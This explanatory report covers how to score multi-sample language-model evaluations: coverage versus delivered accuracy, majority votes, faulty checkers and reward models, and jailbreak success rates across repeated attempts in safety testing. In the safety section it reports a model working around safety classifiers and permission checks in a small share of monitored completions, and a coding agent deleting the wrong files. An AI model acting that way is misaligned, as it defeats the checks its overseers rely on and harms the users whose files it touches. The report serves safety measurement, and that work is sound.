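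The anchored version tests this idea. It samples eight attempts from the base model for each training problem. If none succeeds, it stops rewarding answers to that problem and penalises the model for drifting from the base model on it. This cut the number of lost problems from 654 to 91 and improved the average attempt. Some problems would be lost by chance even between two runs of the same model, but since the anchored version lost only 91, chance probably explains little of the original loss. Stopping GRPO early also helped. In a single run, the model after 300 of the 1,000 training steps had the same average success rate as the final model and a pass@256 of 70.2%, slightly above the base model's.

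So the narrowing appears to be a side effect of how long developers train and what they train on, and they can reduce it. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address the same lack of signal by rewording each training question three times and comparing the answers to all four versions together. This made it less common for every answer to get the same reward, and raised average pass@32 by 5.0% and 4.4% for two small Qwen models. Neither study is broad. The July experiments cover one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, and the account of how rare solutions disappear is based on comparing models before and after training, without tracking those solutions during training.

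They also don't answer the objection about guessing. Someone who picks at random among 10 to 500 equally likely answers succeeds between 0.2% and 10% of the time, the same range where the July study found its losses. Checking only the final answer cannot show whether GRPO removed a rare correct derivation or a habit of guessing widely, and losing that habit would not hurt a user. Dragoi and colleagues mention one remedy, a version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Evaluators could also use programming problems with thorough tests, which random guesses almost never pass. For short numeric answers, the least an evaluator can do is plot a random guesser's pass@k next to that of the two models and disregard any lead that appears only where the guesser also does well.

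## What real selectors recover from a set of samples

A correct sample is useful only if the system hands it over. A selector can do that only on a covered task, where at least one of the k samples is correct. Delivered accuracy is therefore the product of two factors:

delivered accuracy = coverage × share of covered tasks on which the selector picks a correct sample.

Bay and Yearick's majority vote picked a correct answer on 51% of the covered mathematics problems. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' critics picked a correct software repair on 97% of covered tasks.

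The second factor depends on the samples as well as the selector. A random pick would have reached 85% on the repairs, where most samples were correct, but only 31% on the mathematics problems. The factor also tends to fall as k grows, because the tasks solved only with extra samples usually have one correct sample among many wrong ones. The fair baseline for a selector is therefore a random pick from the same samples, which has the accuracy of a single attempt.

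### Majority votes

A majority vote uses only the final answers and returns the most common one. It needs no second model, but it works only when answers are short enough to match, which rules out most programs and essays.

Bay and Yearick prove that as k grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, provided one answer is more probable than any other. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of samples giving each answer approaches the model's probability for that answer. Accuracy on a single task therefore tends to 100% if the most probable answer is correct and to zero if it is wrong. Across a benchmark, accuracy tends to the share of tasks on which that answer is correct.

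Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 answers 408 with probability 0.4 and 398 with probability 0.6.

| k | Coverage | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

More samples make a correct answer almost certain to appear and almost certain to lose.

The vote helps when the errors are spread across many different answers. If the model gives the correct answer, 408, with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1, a vote over many samples is nearly always right. This accounts for much of the vote's success in Bay and Yearick's data. The model got more than half of its samples right on only 20% of the problems, yet the vote was right on 45%.

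Voting can do harm on some tasks without this showing in the benchmark average. In the same data, the vote's average accuracy changed little between about 64 and 256 samples, although in theory it was still falling on some problems and rising on others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a wider gap between voting and coverage for a larger Llama model on 128 competition problems, where the vote stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%.

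### Checkers that accept some wrong answers

A checker examines one sample at a time and accepts or rejects it. It could be a test suite, a language model acting as a judge, or a reward model with a cut-off score. Suppose a sample is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts a correct sample with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A sample then passes with probability

s = tp + f(1 − p).

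If the system delivers a random accepted sample, and nothing when none passes, Iyengar shows that it succeeds with probability

(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

The first factor is the share of accepted samples that are correct, which does not depend on k. The second is the chance that at least one sample passes, which approaches 1 as k grows.

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If one sample in ten is correct, 1,000 samples contain 100 correct answers, which all pass, and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. So 100 of the 145 accepted answers, or 69%, are correct. If only one sample in a hundred is correct, 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones pass, and the share drops to 17%.

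| k | Coverage, p = 0.1 | Delivered, p = 0.1 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Delivered, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 69% | over 99.9% | 17% |

With few samples, the checker does nearly as well as an oracle because it has had little chance to accept a wrong answer, but the accuracy of the answers it delivers stops rising once there are many samples.

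Acceptance by the checker multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 20 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct on the harder task, the checker would have to multiply the odds by 891, so it could accept only about one wrong answer in 900. False acceptances do the most harm on tasks that the model rarely solves, which are also the tasks where repeated sampling is most tempting.

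False rejections do less harm than false acceptances. If a checker rejects half of all correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, the success rate has no ceiling below 100%, and doubling the number of samples roughly makes up for the loss. With a single sample, though, rejecting a correct answer leaves no other to deliver. Iyengar analysed runs of a coding agent on 492 software issues, using a language model's estimate of the probability that each patch was correct. With one run per issue, delivering only patches rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. With two or more runs, delivering the highest-rated patch beat every cut-off Iyengar tried.

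### An experiment with a known error rate

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, deliberately introduced errors into a checker to measure their effect. A one-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Hou graded every answer against the reference, reversed a random share of the verdicts, and used the altered verdicts to choose an answer to each question. The last column is each result divided by the coverage of 77.2%.

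| Selector | Delivered accuracy | Correct picks on covered questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 20.9% | 27% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 59% |
| Checker without errors | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts wrong | 53.1% | 69% |
| 30% of verdicts wrong | 28.7% | 37% |
| 50% of verdicts wrong | 21.1% | 27% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% | 28% |

If the model had the same 20.9% success rate on every question, a checker with a 10% error rate would reach about 70% accuracy. It reaches 53% because the model's success rate is much lower on many questions, where the wrong answers that pass the check can outnumber the right ones. With a 30% error rate, the checker does worse than a simple vote. The format check makes no random errors, but it is no better than picking at random because passing it is nearly unrelated to being correct.

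The same errors did much less harm when Hou used the checker as a training reward. With 10% of verdicts wrong, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that an exact checker gave, while selection kept 57% of its possible gain. A checker that works well in training may therefore be a poor selector, because training averages over thousands of verdicts while each selection depends on only a few.

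Hou's errors were also independent from one sample to the next, so a system could cancel many of them by adding up the verdicts on all samples that give the same answer. This would not help with a checker that repeats its mistake whenever it sees a particular wrong answer, as real checkers often do.

### Test suites

A test suite checks a program on inputs that the suite's developers chose, so it accepts a wrong program whose faults appear only on other inputs. It may also reject a correct program if a test requires a detail that the task left open.

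A checker tends to accept a larger share of wrong programs when a stronger model writes them. Iyengar used the original tests of the HumanEval programming benchmark as the checker and a much larger set of tests as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its false acceptance rate was 0.97. Stroebl and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2024. It probably occurs because a strong model's wrong programs fail only in unusual cases, which a short test suite tends to miss.

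GPT-4o solves most of these problems, so the weak tests have little effect on its average. But on a problem that it solved one time in ten, with a false acceptance rate of 31%, only 26% of the programs that passed would be correct. An error rate measured with last year's model may therefore be far too low for a new one.

Reward models show a similar effect, but it is easier to correct. In Iyengar's comparison of two Llama models, the stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed cut-off more often than the weaker model's for 16 of 19 reward models. Once Iyengar reset the cut-off so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this held for only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would give.

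### Model judges and reward models

A model judge reads the question and the proposed answer, usually with the reasoning, but has no answer key. It typically fails by accepting a plausible but wrong answer. Other judges often accept the same answer, so adding more judges may help little.

Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, the same competition problems that Bay and Yearick used. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine such calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4% respectively, so the ratio of the two rates, t/f, fell slightly from 1.84 to 1.79. Delivered accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

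On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, extra calls helped more. A majority vote over nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge and 7% more correct ones, which raised delivered accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples. Iyengar proves that, for a single task with many samples, repeated judging raises the ceiling only if it raises t/f. That depends on how many wrong answers most of the judges would accept, which an evaluator can find out from a small set of labelled answers.

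Shared errors also limit the benefit of sampling from two models instead of one. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same competition problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. Mixing their samples added 1.6 points, but would have added 5 if their failures had been independent.

With a reward model, the system usually delivers the sample with the highest score. As k grows, the winning score rises, so accuracy depends more on how often the highest-scoring samples are correct. A reward model can separate good answers from bad ones well on average and still fail to do so among the highest-scoring ones. Weaver, which combines the scores of a set of weak checkers, reached 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

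Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, tested a different learned checker, which estimates how likely the model's reasoning would be if the proposed answer were right. Korman compared it with a vote only on tasks whose 32 samples included both right and wrong answers, since every selector gets the same result on the others. On Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, the checker picked a correct sample 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the vote. On GSM8K the figures were 76.5% and 75.4%, a difference within the noise.

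The checker and the vote tied overall on GSM8K, but each did better on a different kind of problem. When correct answers were in the minority, the checker picked one 38% of the time and the vote 19%. When they were in the majority, the checker picked one 93% of the time and the vote 99.7%. The large gain on Countdown matters less in practice because a few lines of ordinary code can verify a Countdown answer exactly. A learned checker is most useful where no such code exists, but the evidence for those tasks is weaker.

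### Human choice and research proposals

People can judge outputs that no program can test, such as a plan or an essay, but they have limited time, misread things and disagree with one another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement between reviewers in AI safety research, where nobody knows in advance which idea will succeed. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement with other researchers was 53% before the discussion and 68% for revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

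The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best language model agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the models they tested were within two standard deviations of guessing. Using a judge with 60% accuracy to choose between a good proposal and a bad one raises the chance of picking the good one only from 50% to 60%.

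The best model reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals written for different requests. That figure may overstate how well a selector would do, because a selector chooses among samples written for the same request. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same request, models put too much weight on how directly each one answers it.

The sample is small, so each model's result has a margin of about 10 points either way. The 77% also applies only to pairs with a clear difference in score, so people would probably agree less often on an ordinary set of samples. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to reach a considered opinion. Agreement with researchers also doesn't show that a choice was right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

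### Gaps that come from noise

The selection gap can also look larger than it is. If an evaluator estimates the quality of several options and takes the highest estimate, the winner is likely to be one it overestimated. Suppose ten samples are equally good and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the highest score will exceed the true quality by 1.54 standard deviations of the error.

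Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, found this effect when comparing models. They trained five versions of the same vision-language model on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and had each version answer each of 240 test problems 16 times. They counted a problem as solved if a version's success rate was at least 10%, as in Dragoi and colleagues' Cover@τ, which takes two successes in 16 answers. The share of problems solved was 11.3 percentage points higher for an oracle that picked the best version for each problem than for the best single version.

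Such a gap can appear even if the versions are identical. Suppose all five have a true success rate of 5% on a problem, so none reaches the threshold. Each still has a 19% chance of getting two or more successes in 16 answers, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 65%.

To measure how much of the gap was noise, Cakiroglu and colleagues pooled the 80 results on each problem and randomly reassigned them to five imaginary versions. This keeps the difficulty of each problem but removes any real difference between the versions. The shuffled data gave an average gap of 9.6 points, so noise alone could account for most of the 11.3-point gap. They also chose the best version for each problem using eight answers and scored it on the other eight, which reduced the gap to 2.0 points. None of the methods they tried for choosing or combining the versions gave a detectable improvement.

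A small real advantage may remain, because the shuffling test detected a true gap of about 5 points in only half of the simulations. When 64 new answers were drawn per version, the measured gap fell to 5.8 points, where noise alone would be expected to produce a gap of 4.7.

Coverage does not have this bias if the evaluator can tell for certain which samples are correct, because every task counted as covered then has a correct sample. A faulty oracle, however, can inflate coverage. If hidden tests accept 5% of wrong programs, independently of one another, a model that never solves a task will appear to cover it 99.4% of the time with 100 samples. The apparent selection gap then includes samples that were never correct, which no selector could recover. Using one set of tests to find the best sample and a separate, stricter set to grade it would expose much of this error.

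### When the oracle is real

A proof checker such as Lean checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the ones before. It may reject a sound idea that the model has written down badly, but it accepts practically no false proofs of the statement it was given. The system can therefore return any proof that passes, so its best-of-k score is the performance users get. Best-of-k also applies to an attacker who can see at once whether an attempt has worked.

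Mathematics results from 2026 show how far this can go. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Failed attempts along the way do not weaken such a proof. A vote among 100 informal proofs would have been much weaker evidence, since most of them could contain the same tempting mistake.

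The checker's guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard theorem into an easy or false one. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. More samples do not help, because they all try to prove the same wrong statement, and a larger k makes it more likely that one will exploit the error. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but that is far less work than reading the proof. The risk is lower for a famous conjecture, whose meaning many people can check, than for a new theorem that a model has formulated.

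Many AI-generated proofs still come without proof code that a computer can check. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% of them included such code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers must judge the arguments in the rest some other way.

Even with a perfect checker, failed runs cost money. Retraction Watch reported that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had been given about 4,000. The cost of those 372 results includes the runs on all the other problems. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid on a test in which a system that consulted several models sometimes cost almost $1,000 and still gave a wrong answer.

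A system with a real checker can stop at the first success. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success rate as using the whole budget and cost 5% to 25% less. Even with early stopping, a model that finds a proof once in 200 attempts, at $10 each, costs $2,000 per proof on average, the same as a model that costs $2,000 per attempt and succeeds the first time.

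## Repeated sampling in safety evaluations

An attacker who can tell immediately whether an attempt worked has a real oracle, like a mathematician with a proof checker. Other people who receive a harmful output may be unable to check it, or may never have wanted it. The right score for a safety test therefore depends on who, if anyone, chooses among the outputs.

### Misuse and accidents

Suppose someone wants a model to write malicious code and can test each version on a spare computer. One working version in a hundred is enough, because the attacker can easily discard the rest. The relevant risk is the chance of at least one harmful output in k attempts, which is pass@k with harm counted as success. Safety researchers call it the attack success rate at k attempts. The attacker's budget limits k, and the developer can limit it further by closing accounts that keep sending suspicious requests.

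A user who cannot tell a working answer from a false one also faces the selection gap. Anthropic tested this kind of user before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists errors that reviewers found in the model's advice on biological and chemical threats, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten and figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward. More attempts help users who miss these errors much less than pass@k suggests, because convincing wrong answers can outnumber the right ones, as with a faulty checker.

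An accident, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong files, happens before anyone can compare that run with a better one. The expected number of accidents is the failure rate per use multiplied by the number of uses. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In July, Anthropic had given the same upper limit for similar behaviour by Claude Opus 5. A rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 cases in a billion completions. The true rate may be higher, because monitoring can miss cases.

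### What a test without failures rules out

If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% at p = 0.3%. A test of 1,000 trials without a failure therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.3% is still possible and would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. For n trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, so an evaluator needs about three million such trials to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses. Giving rare outcomes extra weight, as in flood forecasting, does not help when none occur in the test.

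The calculation also assumes that the trials are drawn at random from real uses. Suppose 2% of requests always cause a failure. A test of 1,000 different requests would almost certainly include some of them. A test of ten requests with 100 attempts at each also has 1,000 trials, but it would include none of them 82% of the time.

An evaluator can learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close each request came to causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful output, even when a single sample would almost always be safe. They converted each probability p to the score −log(−log p), took the ten highest scores, and plotted the logarithm of the share of requests above each score. Extreme value theory predicts roughly a straight line for the highest scores, so they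 extended the line to estimate how likely the worst request in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful output.

From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The worst request matters most to a misuser who can find it and send it again. For accidents, Jones and colleagues compute the chance of at least one failure in n uses as

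1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the failure probability of the i-th request. Many small probabilities can make this chance large even if no single request is very dangerous.

### The same average with different risks

Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts, averaged over all harmful requests. If every request has the same 1% rate, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. But some requests are usually much easier than others. Researchers often describe this variation with a Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1. Beta(α, β) has mean α/(α + β), so Beta(0.1, 9.9) also has a mean of 1%. With this distribution, about half of the requests have a success rate below 0.01%, and a few have rates high enough to bring the average up to 1%.

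*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the success rate after k attempts when the rates follow a Beta distribution:

1 − Γ(α + β)Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Rates follow Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
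| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Treating all requests alike overstates the risk at k = 100 almost threefold, because the easy requests succeed early and the rest hardly ever succeed.

This applies to someone who repeats one request. In ordinary use, requests are usually new, so only the average rate matters, as it did for an agent given unrelated jobs. If 100 users each send a request drawn at random from the same Beta distribution, the chance that at least one gets a harmful output is 63%.

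### Extrapolating to more attempts

Running 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so evaluators want to predict the result from fewer attempts. The simplest method uses each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. A request with no successes in 100 attempts has a predicted risk of zero, however large k is, so the prediction tends to be too low.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution instead. They run n attempts on each request, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. This beta-binomial fit allows for the possibility that a request with no observed successes may still have a small success rate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that an earlier method, which sorted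 the observed rates into bins before fitting, can put too much weight on rates near zero.

For large k, the share of requests that never succeed shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). The prediction therefore needs only α and the success rate after n attempts:

risk at k ≈ 1 − (1 − risk at n) × (n/k)^α.

In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, the risk at 100 attempts is 21.7%. Increasing the attempts tenfold multiplies the remaining 78.3% by 0.1^0.1, or 0.79, which gives a predicted risk of 38% at 1,000 attempts. The exact figure is 37%.

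Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two target models and two automatic graders. They made 10,000 attempts per request to find the true rates, then used 100 of those attempts to predict the risk at 1,000. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. One attack method was less successful than another on a single attempt but overtook it after 15.

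These results are good, but the test was fairly easy because at least 72% of requests in every combination succeeded within 1,000 attempts. Safety evaluators often need to predict the risk for a well-defended model, where there may be hardly any successes to fit. The predictions also mostly erred in the dangerous direction, too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. The largest error was 6 points, with a prediction of 82.5% and a true rate of 88.6%.

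Feng and colleagues checked whether the observed counts were consistent with the assumed Beta shape, and nine of the 12 combinations passed. They attribute the other three to borderline results or too many requests with rates near 0 or 1, although one of the three had a p-value below 0.001. Even a pass is weak evidence about the requests that matter most for extrapolation. A request that succeeds once in 300 attempts on average has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but a 96% chance in 1,000.

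Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that testing more requests does not solve this problem, for the same reason as in Frongillo and colleagues' result about polynomials. If p is a request's success rate, the expected share of requests with no success in k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, a polynomial of degree k in p. Counts from n attempts per request determine such averages only up to degree n. When k is greater than n, different distributions of success rates usually fit the same counts perfectly but give different predictions.

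They measured the ambiguity with Brown and colleagues' public data, which contain 10,000 samples per problem. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on competition mathematics, 3.1% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If an evaluator made only 16 attempts per problem, any figure from 0.003% to 7.6% would fit the results, even with an unlimited number of problems. With 64 attempts, the range was 3.08% to 3.19%. The number of attempts needed depends on the data, but 16 can be too few.

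Singh and Singh also fitted the beta-binomial model to 64 attempts. On three of the four datasets, it predicted a success rate at 1,000 attempts that was 1 to 4 percentage points too low. On the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved, compared with about 0.2% estimated from the data. They emphasise that this understates the unsolved share by a factor of at least 85. In a safety test, the same error would matter little, because it would mean predicting a risk of 99.999% instead of 99.8%. The errors on the other three datasets would matter more, because they would make a model look safer than it is.

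A Beta distribution also implies that every request will succeed eventually, which may not be true against some defences. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the success rate against one defended Llama 2 model rose from 40.7% at 1,200 attempts to 53.3% at 2,400. If the share of unsuccessful requests had kept shrinking at the same power of k, the success rate would have reached 68% at 7,200 attempts, but it levelled off at 58%. The attack may never succeed on the remaining requests, or it may succeed too rarely to show in 7,200 attempts.

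Finally, the method assumes that attempts are independent and that each request's success rate stays fixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, points out that near-identical attempts, independent variations and attacks that adapt to earlier answers produce different curves. An attacker who learns from failures may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Feng and colleagues sampled their attempts independently, so their results don't show whether the method is accurate for such attackers.

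If the risk at 1,000 attempts matters, measuring it directly is safer. The evaluator can stop sampling a request after its first confirmed success, so only the resistant requests need all 1,000 attempts.

### Grading errors add up

A grader's false alarms can dominate the result of a hundred attempts even if they hardly affect the result of one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, collected 100 answers from a small Llama 2 model to each of 50 harmful requests, without changing the requests' wording. They counted a request as a success if the grader accepted at least one of the 100 answers. The table compares the results with those for one answer per request.

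| Grader | One answer | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with a scoring guide | 0% | 50% |
| Informal review by hand | not reported | about 42% |

The refusal check accepts any answer that contains none of the phrases on a list, and some of the answers it accepted were incoherent. The scoring guide also includes criteria for how specific and convincing an answer is. Grading standards alone may not explain the differences between the graders' results, because a separate scoring model chose which answer went to the classifier, and the paper does not fully specify which answers each grader received.

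Even the stricter grader's 50% could have come from a small error rate, just as faulty hidden tests can inflate coverage. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader that wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, with independent errors, will count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 answers each, even if the model never produces anything harmful. With 100 answers, an error rate of 0.7% is enough to produce 50%. So 99% accuracy on single answers is not enough to validate a grader for repeated sampling. An evaluator can remove most false successes by having a person confirm at least one harmful answer for each request that the grader counts as a success.

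The hand review suggests that most of the 50% was real, because its results largely matched the stricter grader's on which requests had succeeded. One author did the review informally, and the study covered only 50 requests and one old model. Still, the model had refused all 50 requests when asked once, so a single refusal was poor evidence that it would keep refusing.

The grader also affects comparisons between attacks. In the main part of the study, one attack method ranked first of eight under the refusal check, with an average success rate of 96.0%, and last under the stricter grader, with 2.7%. The answers it elicited often contained no refusal but did not fulfill the request either.

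### The best attack and the typical attack

Researchers often report results for the setting of an attack method that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 settings of one method on 100 harmful requests. Against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests. The average over all settings was 15.94%, so reporting only the best setting would overstate the average about fivefold. Yet for every request, at least one setting succeeded.

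| Target model | Average setting | Best setting | Any of the 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The best setting's score is therefore about right for an attacker who has read the paper and tries the recommended setting once. It is too high for an attacker who picks a setting at random, and too low for one who can try them all and recognise success.

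The average column depends on which settings the researchers included, and adding more ineffective ones would lower it. In the last column, the attacker gets 36 attempts per request, so part of the advantage may come from retrying rather than from the variety of settings. Repeating the best setting 36 times would show how large that part is.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone carry out a serious attack. A best-of-k score is a cautious choice for these tests because it is an upper bound on any selector's score. Developers who report it need not guess how well misusers can judge the answers. If the score is low, they can rule out a high success rate for anyone who makes the same k attempts under the same conditions.

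Someone misusing a model may make many more attempts than the evaluator did. If a model fails a task five times out of five, its success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were 5%, all five attempts would fail 77% of the time, but 100 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

A best-of-k score is also too low if a misuser can check the work at every step. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete run succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or 0.1%, so the best of five complete runs succeeds only 0.5% of the time. Someone who can check each step and make up to five attempts at it succeeds with probability (1 − 0.5^5)^10, or 73%. Both approaches use at most 50 step attempts in total.

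The score can also be too low because of the test conditions. The model may refuse a task it could do, or someone misusing it may have better tools and more time than the test provides. The grader may reject an approach that would work. Anthropic acknowledges that the scoring of an automated biology test may exclude some valid solutions and pass others that would not work.

For the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic addressed refusals by running the cybersecurity tests with safeguards off. For the biology tests in which refusals would have lowered the scores, it took several results from an earlier "helpful-only" version without harmlessness safeguards. These choices make the results more cautious without increasing k.

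For repeated attempts, the card mostly reports averages and totals. In ExploitBench, the model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and earns up to 16 points per run for reaching successive stages. Anthropic ran five trials per flaw in each of two modes, or 410 runs. The model averaged 11.80 points when it made one uninterrupted attempt, and 12.61 when the software prompted it to keep trying after it stopped early. It produced a complete attack in 222 runs. The card also gives the percentage of points captured in three randomly chosen trials per flaw. This would be a best-of-three score if a point counts when any of the three trials captured it, but the card's wording is unclear on this.

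In a test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic ran five trials from each of 50 starting points. Mythos 5.1 produced a complete attack in 245 of the 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5.

These averages suit comparisons between models because they use every trial and are less noisy than a best-of-five score. But an attacker can usually tell whether an attack program works, so coverage is closer to the real risk, and it can't be calculated from the totals. The 222 complete attacks in ExploitBench could have come from all 41 flaws, or from as few as 23 if nearly every run on those flaws succeeded. Opus 5's 131 successes on Firefox could have come from as few as 27 of the 50 starting points or as many as all 50. Publishing the number of successes for each flaw or starting point would let readers calculate coverage without further runs.

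## How to report a multi-sample evaluation

An evaluator should choose the main measure based on how people will use the system, because that determines who, if anyone, picks among the samples.

| Use | Main measure | Supporting measures |
|---|---|---|
| One unattended answer | Average success rate (pass@1) | Success counts per task, severity of the failures |
| Several answers shown to a person | Share of cases in which people choose a correct answer | Pass@k for the number shown, time spent choosing |
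| Automatic selection | Delivered performance at the k in use | Coverage, selection gap, average success rate, cost per correct result |
| Repeated service on the same job | Pass^k for the number of repetitions | Average success rate, success counts per task |
| Forecast that feeds a planner | Energy score of random samples | CRPS of the quantities the planner uses, closest distance for paths derived by a fixed method |

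A person shown several answers may overlook the correct one, so only a test with people directly measures how often they choose a correct answer. Without such a test, pass@k, with k set to the number of answers shown, gives an upper bound on that rate. Pass@k can be the main measure when an exact checker selects the answer or, in a safety test, when an attacker can tell which attempts worked.

Pass^k suits fewer uses than some of its supporters suggest. The chance that an agent succeeds on its first attempt is pass@1, but *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for testing agents, recommends pass^k for unattended agents because people expect them to succeed on the first attempt. Its example is an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task would get the same scores, and a customer with a single job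 would want to know its pass@1 of 70%.

### What readers need to know

A pass@5 of 80% can describe very different systems. To interpret such a figure, readers need the following information:

- The number of attempts per task, n, and the k used in the score. If both are 5, each task counts as simply solved or unsolved, while a larger n gives a less noisy estimate of the same quantity.
- The model version, the company serving it, the prompt, the time limit and the sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A temperature of 0 does not make repeated runs unnecessary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that coding agents' scores still varied between runs.
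- How the selector works and what it could see, especially whether it had access to the tests that determine the grade.
- Whether the evaluator fixed k before seeing the results. If one system leads at small k and another at large k, someone who chooses k afterwards can choose the winner.
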